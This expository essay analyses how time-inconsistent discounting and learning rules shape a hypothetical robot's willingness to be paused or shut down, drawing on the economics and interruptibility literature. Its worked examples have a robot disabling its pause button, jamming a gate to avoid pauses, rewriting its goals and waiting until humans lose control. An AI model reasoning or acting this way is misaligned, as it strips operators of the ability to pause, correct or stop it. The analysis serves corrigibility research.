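The naive robot agrees to a pause on Monday without knowing that it will refuse on Tuesday. A *sophisticated* robot with the same discount function foresees this change and can plan for it. Strotz describes two strategies for doing so, which he calls precommitment and consistent planning. An agent that precommits restricts its later choices, like Ulysses ordering his crew to tie him up before the ship passes the Sirens. An agent that uses consistent planning accepts that its preferences will change and chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out.

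### A game between successive selves

To find a consistent plan, we treat the agent at each step as a separate player, or "self", that controls only that step's action and judges the future by its own weights. We start with the last self, which has no later selves to consider, and work backwards, finding each self's best action given what the later ones will do. Strotz proposed this method, called consistent planning, and Robert Pollak developed it in 1968. In game theory the result is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a plan that no self can improve on by changing only its own action.

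In an example from Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), an agent can take an option or continue to a second step. By its present weights, the option is worth 8 and the best outcome after continuing is worth 9, but at the second step the agent would choose a different outcome, worth only 5 by those same weights. A naive agent continues and gets the 5, while a sophisticated agent takes the 8.

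Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such plan exists as long as rewards in the far future add almost nothing to the total. This holds even if the agent runs forever and its discount function changes with age. There may be several such plans, and the agent's selves at different times may value them differently.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, compare naive and sophisticated policies with *resolute* policies, which maximise value as judged at the start and keep to that judgement.

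In their example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising the next day costs 16, and the benefits a day later are worth 30. If the agent weights outcomes t days away by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth 1 at the start, but exercising is worth −1 when the next day comes. The resolute agent joins and exercises, the naive one joins but doesn't exercise, and the sophisticated one never joins because it foresees that it wouldn't exercise.

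Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, all three policies are the same as the ordinary optimal policy. An operator therefore only needs to know how a robot plans if the robot's discounting is time-inconsistent.

Lattimore and Hutter work out which discounting is consistent when an agent's weights on future dates can change as it ages. The agent's plans stay the same in every environment if and only if its weights at each age are proportional to its original weights for the same dates. Exponential discounting meets this condition, as does adding up rewards until a fixed date, but a horizon that moves forward with the agent does not. Strotz's result that only exponential discounting is consistent applies to the special case in which weights depend only on how far away a date is.

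### Binding itself to accept a pause, or to refuse one

A *commitment device* is an arrangement made now that restricts or penalises one's own later choices. In the Monday and Tuesday case, where a one-day pause raises the prize from 16 to 30, a sophisticated robot knows that it will close the gate on Tuesday, so on Monday it would give up as much as 2 to hand the operator the gate's only key. A naive robot wants the pause just as much on Monday, but it would give up nothing to hand over the key because it expects to leave the gate open anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) point out in *Doing It Now or Later* that only a sophisticated agent would want to restrict its own choices.

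The device could penalize refusal instead of making it impossible. Strotz also suggests that a person might arrange a penalty for their later self. On Tuesday, refusing the pause is worth only 1 more than accepting it, so a penalty slightly larger than 1 for closing the gate would be enough. The robot would agree to this penalty on Monday and never incur it.

The same discounting can also lead the robot to resist a pause. Suppose the operator offers it a reward of 16 on Tuesday for accepting a pause that will make it miss a prize of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the robot again prefers the later 30, but on Tuesday it prefers the immediate 16. A naive robot plans to refuse the offer but accepts it on Tuesday. A sophisticated robot would give up as much as 2 on Monday to jam the gate shut so that it could not accept. Rewarding a hyperbolic agent at the moment it stops may therefore give it a reason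 to act beforehand to make itself impossible to stop.

In both cases, the Monday robot binds itself to whatever leads to the later, larger prize. Whether this helps the operator depends on whether that prize comes from accepting the pause or from avoiding it.

Binding also prevents the agent from reacting to news. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, prefer consistent planning to commitment partly because events may not turn out as the agent expected when it made its plan. If the robot has handed over the key and then discovers on Tuesday that the operator means to scrap it, it can no longer close the gate, which benefits the operator at the robot's expense.

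Lesmana and Pun also show how to train an agent to do this sophisticated planning. The usual method of repeatedly improving a policy loses its guarantee when preferences are time-inconsistent, so their algorithm improves the last step first and works backwards. They tested the algorithm on an investment problem, not on interruptions.

### Disabling the button today or tomorrow

O'Donoghue and Rabin study one-time tasks that are unpleasant immediately and bring a benefit later. Disabling a pause button could be such a task. Suppose that disabling it lowers a robot's utility by 5 on the day it does so, and that each day of postponement lowers its utility by 2 later, because the operator may use the button in the meantime. The robot has quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so it gives everything after today half weight, however distant. On day 30 the operator will seal the panel.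 The robot has years of work ahead, so if the button still works that day, the robot will disable it then rather than lose the chance.

An exponential robot has β = 1, so it compares a loss of 5 today with a loss of 7 tomorrow and disables the button at once. The naive robot compares 5 today with 0.5 × (5 + 2) = 3.5 tomorrow, so it waits. It makes the same comparison every morning and always expects to act the next day. If the operator never sealed the panel, it would put off disabling the button forever.

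The sophisticated robot works backwards from day 30. On day 29, waiting one day would count as 3.5, so it would wait. On day 28, waiting two days would count as 0.5 × (5 + 4) = 4.5, so it would wait then too. On day 27, waiting three days would count as 5.5, so it would act. The same pattern repeats every three days, back to day 0.

| Robot | Panel sealed on day 30 | Panel sealed on day 31 | Panel sealed on day 32 |
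|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Acts on day 0, loses 5 | Acts on day 0, loses 5 | Acts on day 0, loses 5 |
| Sophisticated | Acts on day 0, loses 5 | Acts on day 1, loses 7 | Acts on day 2, loses 9 |
| Naive | Acts on day 30, loses 65 | Acts on day 31, loses 67 | Acts on day 32, loses 69 |

Foresight therefore makes this robot more resistant to being paused. The naive robot leaves the button working for a month, while the sophisticated one with the same preferences disables it within three days. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that, for a task of this kind, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one.

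A sophisticated agent may act before an exponential one. In another of their examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss a sports broadcast to do it. Saturday is the best day overall. The naive person writes it on Sunday, but the sophisticated one writes it on Friday, knowing that if they waited until Saturday, they would put it off again. For the same reason, a robot might disable its button today even if tomorrow would be the best time.

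If nobody ever seals the panel, the sophisticated robot has no last day to reason back from. It could follow any of three timetables, each of which has it act every third day while the button still works, starting today, tomorrow or the day after. On no day would the robot want to depart from the timetable it was following. Lattimore and Hutter describe this as the problem of multiple plans. An operator who knows the robot's preferences exactly still can't tell which day it will choose.

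Making the button harder to disable has very different effects on the two planners. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, analyse the general case, with an immediate cost c and a later cost k for each day of delay. When the naive agent would procrastinate, the sophisticated one acts every

⌈(1 − β)c / (βk)⌉ days

where the brackets mean rounding up. With the figures above, 2.5 rounds up to 3. If disabling the button cost the robot 20, the sophisticated robot would act every tenth day. The naive robot would postpone the job until the last day at any cost above 2. An obstacle that looks effective against naive robots may therefore delay a sophisticated one by only a few days.

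The robot's foresight has to be quite accurate, though. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, show that an agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as one that ignores it. Suppose the robot believes its later selves will have β = 0.6 when the true value is 0.5. It then predicts they will act every second day. It is always willing to wait two days, so it keeps waiting until the panel is about to be sealed, as the naive robot does. In this example, any estimate above about 0.56 has the same result.

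A naive robot could also learn from its own record. Hu and Zhou consider an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly and expects its later selves to do what it did last time. After postponing for thirty days, the robot would expect to postpone for thirty days again. That would be far worse for it than acting today, so in the second round it would disable the button on day 0. In the third round it would expect to act promptly tomorrow, so it would wait until day 27. Within twenty rounds it would settle on the sophisticated timetable. If such a robot can read its own log, a month in which it leaves its button alone is therefore weak evidence about what it will do the next month.

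The sophisticated robot might also look for a commitment device. If it is due to act on day 0, it would rather act on day 1, because it counts that as a loss of 3.5 instead of 5. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 for a timer that will disable the button tomorrow, whatever it prefers by then. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that researchers treat demand for such devices as clear evidence of time inconsistency. An operator who found the timer would have evidence that the robot's preferences are time-inconsistent, and a day to remove the timer.

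### Refusing one pause because it would refuse the next

Foresight can also make a robot refuse pauses that would benefit it. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone with a coupon to see one film on any of four Saturdays, when the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in turn. Suppose a lorry robot can likewise collect a prize of 3 now or let its operator pause it for a week to improve its work. Three pauses in a row would raise the prize to 5, then 8, then 13. The robot can refuse any of them and collect the current prize. As before, β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

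| Robot | Price of avoiding the first pause | Pauses it accepts | Prize it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (β = 1) | −10 | 3 | 13 |
| Naive | −3.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

The naive robot accepts the first two pauses because it expects to collect 13. Before the third pause, it values 13 next week at only 6.5, so it refuses the pause and takes 8. The sophisticated robot foresees this refusal. Accepting the second pause would therefore get it only 8 a week later, which it would value at 4, so it would refuse that pause too and take 5. Accepting the first pause would then get it only 5 next week, worth 2.5 today, so it refuses and takes 3.

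Kleinberg and colleagues study three kinds of commitment device that can stop this unravelling, and all three would work here:

- *Removing an option.* If the third pause is compulsory, the robot accepts the first two willingly, because it can now count on the prize of 13.
- *Adding a bypass.* If the operator offers a single three-week pause with no chance to back out, the robot accepts it.
- *Paying now for a larger reward later.* If the robot can raise the final prize to slightly more than 16 by giving up slightly more than 3 now, it will do so, and its later selves will then accept every pause.

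These methods are not equally reliable in more complicated tasks. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that removing a small, well-chosen share of the options can prevent the worst losses, and that bypasses also help a great deal. But in some tasks, increasing the rewards still leaves the agent with a tiny fraction of what it could have collected. An operator planning a series of upgrades might therefore do better to make the last pause compulsory than to promise a bigger reward at the end.

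### How badly each planner can do

Kleinberg and colleagues also compare the planners in the worst case, representing a task as a network of states. The agent multiplies the cost or reward of its next step by b, which corresponds to 1/β.

When the agent is minimising losses, a sophisticated planner never loses more than b times the lowest possible total, while a naive planner's total can exceed the lowest by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. When the agent is collecting rewards, the naive planner does better in the worst case. It always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated planner may collect an exponentially small fraction of it. The lorry examples, where b is 2, illustrate both bounds. The sophisticated robot loses at most 9 over its button when it could have lost 5, and the naive robot collects 8 out of a possible 13.

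These results measure how well the agent does for itself, which is different from how easy it is to pause. With immediate costs, foresight helps the robot stop putting off disabling its button, so the robot does better. With immediate rewards, foresight makes it refuse upgrades that would have benefited it, so it does worse. The operator meets more resistance in both cases.

Raising the reward for a task can stop a sophisticated agent from starting it, which could be a problem for an operator who wants to reward a robot for completing a shutdown procedure. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a sophisticated agent with b = 2 will start a task for a reward of 9 or 11 but not for 10. The first step costs 3. The agent can then finish at once for another 3, or wait a step and finish for 5. With a reward of 9, the agent knows that it would give up if it waited, because the last step would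 feel like 10. It therefore expects to finish at once, and the task feels like 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 at the start. With a reward of 10, it would still finish after waiting, and its later self would choose to wait. The task then feels like 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 at the start, which is more than the reward, so the agent never begins.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a very slight bias can seriously harm naive people when costs are immediate, and sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. Suppose that β is 0.95, disabling the button costs 5, and each day's delay costs 0.2. The naive robot counts the cost of acting tomorrow as 0.95 × 5.2 = 4.94, which is less than the 5 it would cost to act today, so it waits. After making the same choice every day for a thousand days, it has lost 200 by putting off a cost of 5.

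Lattimore and Hutter's conclusion that nearly consistent discounting leads to little regret seems more comforting, but the two results are compatible. They prove that the value an agent loses by changing its plans, as judged at the start, is limited by the sum of the differences between its successive discount functions. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter are therefore harmless. But the sum includes every step until the remaining rewards become negligible, so a 5% bias that recurs daily can add up to a large total over a thousand days.

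### Rewriting the discount function

An AI system might be able to remove the inconsistency altogether by changing its goals. Miller and Yampolskiy accept Omohundro's argument that agents usually try to preserve their goals, but note that an agent may benefit from changing them if the change makes other agents treat it better, for example because it can no longer give in to blackmail. To a time-inconsistent agent, its later selves are in some respects other agents, so it might change its goals to make those later selves do what it wants now.

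Their example is an agent with weights of 1/(1 + t). It could replace them with

1 / (1 + t + m)

where m is the number of steps since the change. As the agent ages, m grows and each future date gets closer, so the weight on any given date stays the same. The rewritten agent meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. In Skalse and Abate's terms, it has turned itself into a resolute agent.

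If the lorry robot makes this change on Monday, then on Tuesday it will still value the pause at 10 and refusing at 8, so it will leave the gate open. But the change preserves whatever weights the robot has at the time, so if it waits until Tuesday, it will preserve weights that favour refusing. If the operator offers a reward on Tuesday for accepting a pause that loses the larger prize, a robot that rewrote itself on Monday will turn the offer down.

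Over a longer period, the change makes the robot steadily more patient. Suppose it starts with the earlier hyperbolic weights, with κ = 1/9, and is one step from a prize of 100 when the interruption begins.

| Steps since the rewrite | Most it would give up to avoid a ten-step pause | Most it would give up to avoid a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 31.7 | 95.0 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 99.1 |
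| 1,000 | 1.0 | 99.9 |

Without the rewrite, the robot would stay in the first row forever. The rewrite makes it almost indifferent to a pause that is sure to end, but slightly increases its incentive to avoid a shutdown. An operator could interrupt the robot much more easily, but only if the robot trusted the operator to restart it.

This is also a rare case where an agent might welcome an operator's changes to its goals. A sophisticated robot that could not rewrite its own discount function would give up reward to have an engineer do it, while a naive robot would see no need for the change.

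Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not make the change, or might delay it. Its makers may have prevented it from altering its goals. It may dislike the alteration itself, or see the conflict as part of what it values. It may have other ways to bind its later selves, such as making them less intelligent or less well informed, so that they follow the earlier plan rather than trust their own judgement. It may be waiting until people no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can change its goals. It may have something more urgent to do, since an AI system racing to claim resources in an expanding universe would lose some of them forever in the nanoseconds the change takes. Finally, it may have no single measure of elapsed time to use for m, because time passes at different rates for objects moving at different speeds or in different gravitational fields.

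The possibility that the agent is waiting matters most to an operator, because an agent that hasn't changed its discount function may still be able to. An ordinary pause creates a difficulty similar to the one from relativity. If the robot counts m in its own steps, the count stops while it is paused. After a pause of a hundred steps, m is a hundred too low, and the robot is less patient than its earlier self intended. To keep to the original plan, it would have to check the calendar when it restarts.

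A rewrite would also make the robot harder to predict. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour when the agent follows a slightly random version of one of their three policies. They prove that in nearly every environment that is certain to end, even unlimited observation doesn't reveal enough about the rewards to determine what the agent would do under a discount function that treats the first step of delay differently. The rewritten function treats that step differently whenever m is above zero. An operator who had watched the robot for years before the change might therefore not know which pauses it would accept afterwards.

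## An agent that discounts because it may be interrupted

An agent may value a late reward less because it might not be around to collect it. Suppose the lorry robot values a full lorry equally at any date, but believes there is a 10% chance at each step that its operator will scrap it. A reward of 100 twenty steps away is then worth 0.9²⁰ × 100, or 12.2, because the robot has a 12.2% chance of lasting that long. An otherwise identical robot that is sure it will survive but discounts with γ = 0.9 gives the reward the same value.

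The chance per step that the agent is stopped or the reward lost, given that this hasn't happened yet, is the *hazard rate*. Saklakov's agent faced a known hazard rate as well as having a γ of its own. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, write the hazard as a continuous rate λ. The agent survives each step with probability e^(−λ), so a known hazard has the same effect as discounting with

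γ = e^(−λ)

When λ is small, the chance of being stopped in a given step is close to λ. Fedus and colleagues show that the two kinds of agent agree on the value of every policy. Their proof assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the hazard, but a robot that can close the gate can change it.

### When the hazard rate is unknown

The robot may not know how likely its operator is to scrap it. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, gives an extreme case of this doubt, where some promises of a later reward are good and the rest are worthless. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that its operator will scrap it tonight and a 90% chance that the operator never will. It discounts a reward tomorrow by 10%, and a reward next year by the same 10%. Its discounting is steep at first and then flat, although it has no preference for early rewards.

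In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that a certain kind of doubt about the hazard produces exactly hyperbolic weights. Suppose the robot's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, so that low rates are more likely than high ones:

p(λ) = (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ)

For any given λ, the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the possible values of λ gives

∫₀^∞ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) / (1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt)

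With κ = 0.1, the robot gives a reward a hundred steps away a weight of 0.09. If it knew the hazard rate was 0.1, the weight would be 0.00005. The first weight is so much higher because it is an average over possible hazard rates, and the low rates account for nearly all of the robot's chance of lasting a hundred steps.

In November 2026, Tannira and Bettencourt derived a more general version. They use a gamma distribution, which has an extra number n that is larger when the agent is surer of the rate. The weights are then

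(1 + κt/n)^(−n)

Setting n to 1 gives Sozou's hyperbola, and as n grows the weights approach those of an exponential discounter. Halevy had already derived an equivalent formula in 2005. Tannira and Bettencourt place the formula in a wider account of discounting, in which hazards are one source of discounting and built-in impatience is another.

### What the robot learns from being left alone

A robot that is still running after s steps has some evidence that it is fairly safe. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies its initial belief in each λ by e^(−λs), the chance of surviving that long at that rate. The result is another exponential distribution, with mean

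κ / (1 + κs)

With κ = 0.1, ninety steps without interruption lower the expected hazard from 0.1 to 0.01. The weight on a reward t steps later is now

(1 + κs) / (1 + κ(s + t))

The robot has become more patient, but it is time-consistent because the ratio of its weights on any two fixed dates T₁ and T₂ is (1 + κT₂)/(1 + κT₁) however many steps have passed. Without rewriting its discount function, the robot discounts the way Miller and Yampolskiy's agent does after rewriting its own.

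The naive hyperbolic robot agreed on Monday to a one-day pause that would raise its prize from 16 to 30, then refused it on Tuesday. Another robot might have the same discount weights on Monday (κ = 1 per day) because it faces an unknown hazard. If it survived until Tuesday, it would lower its expected hazard to 1/2 per day. It would then value the prize of 30 on Wednesday at 20, which is more than 16, so it would still accept the pause.

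Halevy proves that this consistency doesn't depend on how the hazard changes over time. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, and any built-in preference for early rewards depends only on the length of the delay, it is time-consistent if and only if that preference is exponential. A robot can therefore combine γ = 0.99 with any beliefs about its survival and never reverse a plan without new information.

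Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) note in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that "hyperbolic discounting" can mean either that an agent is more patient when choosing between two later dates than between two earlier ones, or that it changes its mind about the same two dates as they approach. Sozou's model produces only the first effect.

Dasgupta and Maskin add that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal, because an agent discounts less after surviving and so should become more determined to wait. This claim goes too far, because when the robot compared Tuesday and Wednesday back on Monday, it had already allowed for what it would know if it survived until Tuesday.

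If the hazard grows with age, the robot's estimate of it falls more slowly. Halevy considers people whose risk of death rises by a fixed proportion each year from a starting level they don't know. Suppose the robot's hazard rate grows by about 2% per step and its initial expected value is again 0.1. After ninety steps without an interruption, the robot expects a rate of about 0.023, instead of the 0.01 it would expect if the rate were constant. If the rate grew by more than 10% per step, the expected rate would rise from the start, even though the robot hadn't been interrupted.

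### Hyperbolic weights without the learning

Fedus and colleagues built an agent that acts on hyperbolic weights. This was difficult because standard methods of reinforcement learning calculate the value of one state from the value of the next, which works only with exponential discounting. They got round the problem with the identity

1/(1 + κt) = ∫₀¹ γ^(κt) dγ

A hyperbolically discounted value is thus an average of exponentially discounted ones. Their neural network learned values for many discount factors at once, and the agent acted on a weighted average of those values.

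They first tested it in a simple environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but are more dangerous. The researchers trained the agent without any danger, then compared its value estimates with the rewards it could expect under a hidden level of danger chosen at random for each attempt.

When the hyperbolic agent's κ matched the true hazard distribution, its mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent, which uses a single γ. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the hyperbolic agent's assumptions were wrong. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution, its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the best exponential agent. When its κ was half the true value, its error was 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent's.

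The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard program on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned many discount factors and acted on only one did nearly as well. The improvement therefore came mainly from the extra learning and is little evidence that acting hyperbolically helps.

Later work has not made hyperbolic discounting an obvious choice either. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) describes several newer methods, including one for continuous control, that still need careful tuning. In the paper's experiments, an AI system decided when to nudge simulated people who discounted hyperbolically. When the system also had to learn how the environment worked, it did better by treating the people as exponential discounters, even if it knew their true discount rate, κ. The environments were small,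 so the result may not hold in larger ones.

The Atari agent also lacks the updating that makes Sozou's agent consistent. At every step it applies the same hyperbolic weights, counting from the present, as if it had learned nothing from surviving. The path experiment doesn't reveal this inconsistency because the agent makes only one decision. A lorry robot built the same way could agree to a pause on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday, even if its designer chose the weights to represent a risk.

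### Making itself safer

A robot that discounts because of a hazard gains by reducing that hazard. Suppose two robots both weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + 0.1t), so each values a prize of 100 that is twenty steps away at 33.3. The first discounts because it believes its operator may scrap it, so it would give up as much as 66.7 to rule that out. The second knows that it will survive but has a built-in preference for early rewards, so it would give up nothing for the same protection.

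If a ten-step pause leaves the first robot exposed to the same hazard, each robot would give up as much as 8.3 to avoid the pause. If the operator can guarantee not to scrap anything during the pause, the first robot loses nothing by waiting, while the second would still give up as much as 8.3. With that guarantee, the first robot in effect discounts by the agent clock instead of the calendar clock.

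The table shows how the first robot changes as it survives. At each point, a prize of 100 is twenty steps away. The last column assumes that the robot learns nothing about the risk of another shutdown from preventing one.

| Steps without interruption | Expected hazard | Most it would give up to end the hazard | Most it would give up to avoid a ten-step pause with the hazard still present | Most it would give up to avoid an immediate shutdown |
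|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 83.3 |
| 990 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 98.0 |

A robot with a built-in preference for early rewards would give up 0, 8.3 and 33.3 in the last three columns, however long it had been running. The longer the robot that learns goes without an interruption, the less reason it has to seize general protection from its operator, but the more reason it has to prevent a shutdown that is about to happen. A long period without interruptions therefore makes it easier for the operator to pause this robot but harder to scrap it.

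The same kind of belief can concern how often the operator pauses the robot. If the robot starts with an expected rate of κ, then after n pauses in s working steps it expects a rate of

(1 + n)κ / (1 + κs)

The first pause doubles this estimate, no matter how long the robot ran beforehand. If the robot loses the same amount in every pause and has a fixed number of working steps left, it now has twice as much to gain by disabling the button. An operator who tests the button could therefore increase the robot's incentive to disable it.

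### Survivors and closed gates

An agent that learns only from its own survival can become too confident that it will keep running. If the true hazard is 0.05 for every robot in a large fleet, about eleven in a thousand will last ninety steps, and each survivor will then expect a hazard of 0.01. A survivor that could see what happened to the rest of the fleet would correct this mistake.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a similar result for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. As long as AIXI survives, its estimated chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. But it may still believe that actions it hasn't tried would be fatal.

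This matters if the robot spent its ninety quiet steps behind a closed gate. It has learned that it is safe with the gate closed, but it knows little about what would happen with the gate open. It might attribute its survival to the closed gate and give up as much to keep it closed as it would have at the start. To make the robot less resistant, the operator would have to let it gain experience with the gate open, ideally including pauses that end as promised.

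### Telling a belief from a taste

An observer can't tell from an agent's choices between early and late rewards alone whether it discounts because it believes it may be interrupted or because it prefers earlier rewards. *The anatomy of choice* likewise points out that fitting a discount rate to people's choices does not reveal what they believe about the future.

The most direct test is to change the risk while keeping the delay fixed. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) distinguish doubt about whether a reward will arrive from a pure preference for early rewards, which would remain even if the reward were guaranteed. An operator could guarantee that the robot will survive until the lorry is full and see whether it still discounts the prize. The operator could also offer the robot protection from being scrapped and see how much reward it would give up in return.

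Both tests fail if the robot doesn't believe the operator. Halevy suggests that people may be distrustful out of habit, even in experiments that promise them certain rewards, and cites a 1956 study in which children chose delayed rewards more often after learning to trust the person making the promise. A robot that still discounts after a guarantee may therefore prefer early rewards, or it may not trust the guarantee.

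Another test is to leave the robot alone and see whether it becomes more patient. If it does, its discounting comes at least partly from a belief that it is revising. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because surviving wouldn't change the discounting of a robot that is certain of its hazard rate. Tannira and Bettencourt's n measures this certainty. With κ = 0.1, ninety steps without an interruption lower the expected hazard to 0.01 when n is 1, but only to about 0.053 when n is 10.

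The operator could also offer the same dated choice twice, as in the test for time consistency. In *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), people chose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, then chose again when the dates were closer. Those who changed their minds were as likely to become more patient as less patient. If they had discounted with fixed hyperbolic weights, more of them would have become less patient than more patient. The result is therefore evidence against such weights, though it doesn't show that the participants were updating beliefs about risk. Mortality can't explain most of people's impatience, because according to Tannira and Bettencourt it would lead to discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed.

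Dasgupta and Maskin show that a consistent agent can reverse its choice if rewards may arrive early, so a reversal also doesn't prove that an agent has a built-in taste for early rewards. In their example, a blackbird waits by one of two bushes for fruit that is likely to ripen on a certain date but might ripen sooner.

Suppose instead that the robot can wait at one of two loading bays. A small lorry worth 100 is due at step 10 and a large one worth 125 at step 15. Each has a 5% chance of arriving at each earlier step, and the robot faces a known 10% chance per step of losing the reward. At the start, the small lorry is worth 46.7 and the large one 51.1, so the robot chooses the large one. If neither has arrived after nine steps, the small lorry is certain to come at the next step and is worth 90, while the large one is worth 78.1. If the robot can choose again, it will now switch bays, and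 an observer who didn't know that the lorries could come early might wrongly conclude that it was a naive hyperbolic discounter.

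## Reinforcement learners that are interrupted while they learn

A robot that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without having any beliefs about its operator. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is then 0.5, which is less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designer still wants it to carry boxes.

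Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent extra reward to make up for each interruption. Orseau and Armstrong instead look for learning rules that ignore the interruptions.

### Interruptions as part of the agent

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy rather than an event in the world. The learning algorithm then processes a pause as if the robot had decided to stand still.

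An interruption scheme has three parts. The function I determines when an interruption should start, for example because someone has pressed a button. The policy π_INT is what the robot does during the interruption, such as standing still. The number θ is the probability that the robot responds. The *interruption operator* combines these with the robot's own policy π:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

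Here h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action. If someone has pressed the button and θ is 0.9, the robot stands still with 90% probability and otherwise carries on as usual. So θ measures how reliably the robot obeys the button, not how often people press it.

A button that sometimes fails lets the robot keep learning. If the robot always stopped on entering the loading bay, it would never find out what loading is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 and require it to approach 1 as training continues. One of their schedules is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps and 5% after a billion. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the robot's exploration.

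A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 that gives the following result. Let the robot learn while people interrupt it, then suppose at step t that the interruptions stop for good. The value of carrying on with the learned policy π should approach the value of the best possible policy π*:

V(π*) − V(π) → 0 as t → ∞

In a weaker version, only the average of this difference over time has to approach zero. In either case, the robot should end up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It may still lose a lot of reward in each pause, but it has no reason to give up anything to avoid or cause one.

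### Where an interruption enters the update

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each showing how much discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. When the robot takes an action, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′, both algorithms move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·target

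The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The algorithms differ only in the target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next

Suppose the lorry robot drives into the loading bay, which earns it no reward, and its operator makes it stand still there. Partway through training, its table has a value of 100 for loading in the bay and 40 for standing still. With γ = 0.9, the Q-learning target for driving into the bay is 0.9 × 100 = 90, whatever the robot does next. The Sarsa target is 0.9 × 40 = 36, because the robot stood still next. After many interruptions, a Sarsa robot will have a low estimate for entering the bay with the gate open, and may start closing the gate first. A Q-learning robot learns from the same interruptions what standing still leads to, but it still values entering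 the bay as if it will be free to load there.

Sarsa is called *on-policy* because it learns the value of the behaviour it follows, including interruptions. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it can learn the value of the best behaviour while following a different one. Orseau and Armstrong also propose a variant called Safe Sarsa, whose target uses an a′ drawn from the robot's own policy, even if an interruption has forced the robot to do something different.

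Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible for any fixed discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. They also require the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace and the agent's random exploration to fade.

Ordinary Sarsa has no such guarantee, although the proof uses a single example with γ = 0.5. When γ is 0, the second term of each target disappears, so Sarsa and Q-learning learn the same values and a later interruption affects neither.

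The theorems cover pauses, including long ones. They don't directly cover a permanent shutdown, because they require the agent to visit every state infinitely often, and a scrapped robot can't do that.

### When the discount factor matters

In the example with γ = 0.5, the agent starts in a state where nobody can interrupt it and it earns 0.9 for every step it stays. It can instead earn 1 by moving to a second state, where it can earn another 1 unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. The table compares its options at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1.

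| What the agent does | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves, and is never interrupted | 2 | 1.11 |
| Stays out of reach of interruption | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| Moves, and is interrupted on half its visits to the second state | Less than 1.75 | Between 1.05 and 1.07 |

An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task does best by staying put, out of reach, when γ = 0.5, but does better by moving and accepting the interruptions when γ = 0.1. Staying put reduces its reward by 0.1 immediately, while an interruption reduces it by 1 a step later, and the agent with γ = 0.1 gives little weight to that later loss. Even if every visit to the second state led to an interruption, this agent would gain nothing by staying put, because moving earns it 1 immediately.

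If the agent returns to the first state after each visit to the second, staying out of reach is better when

γ(θ − 0.1) > 0.1

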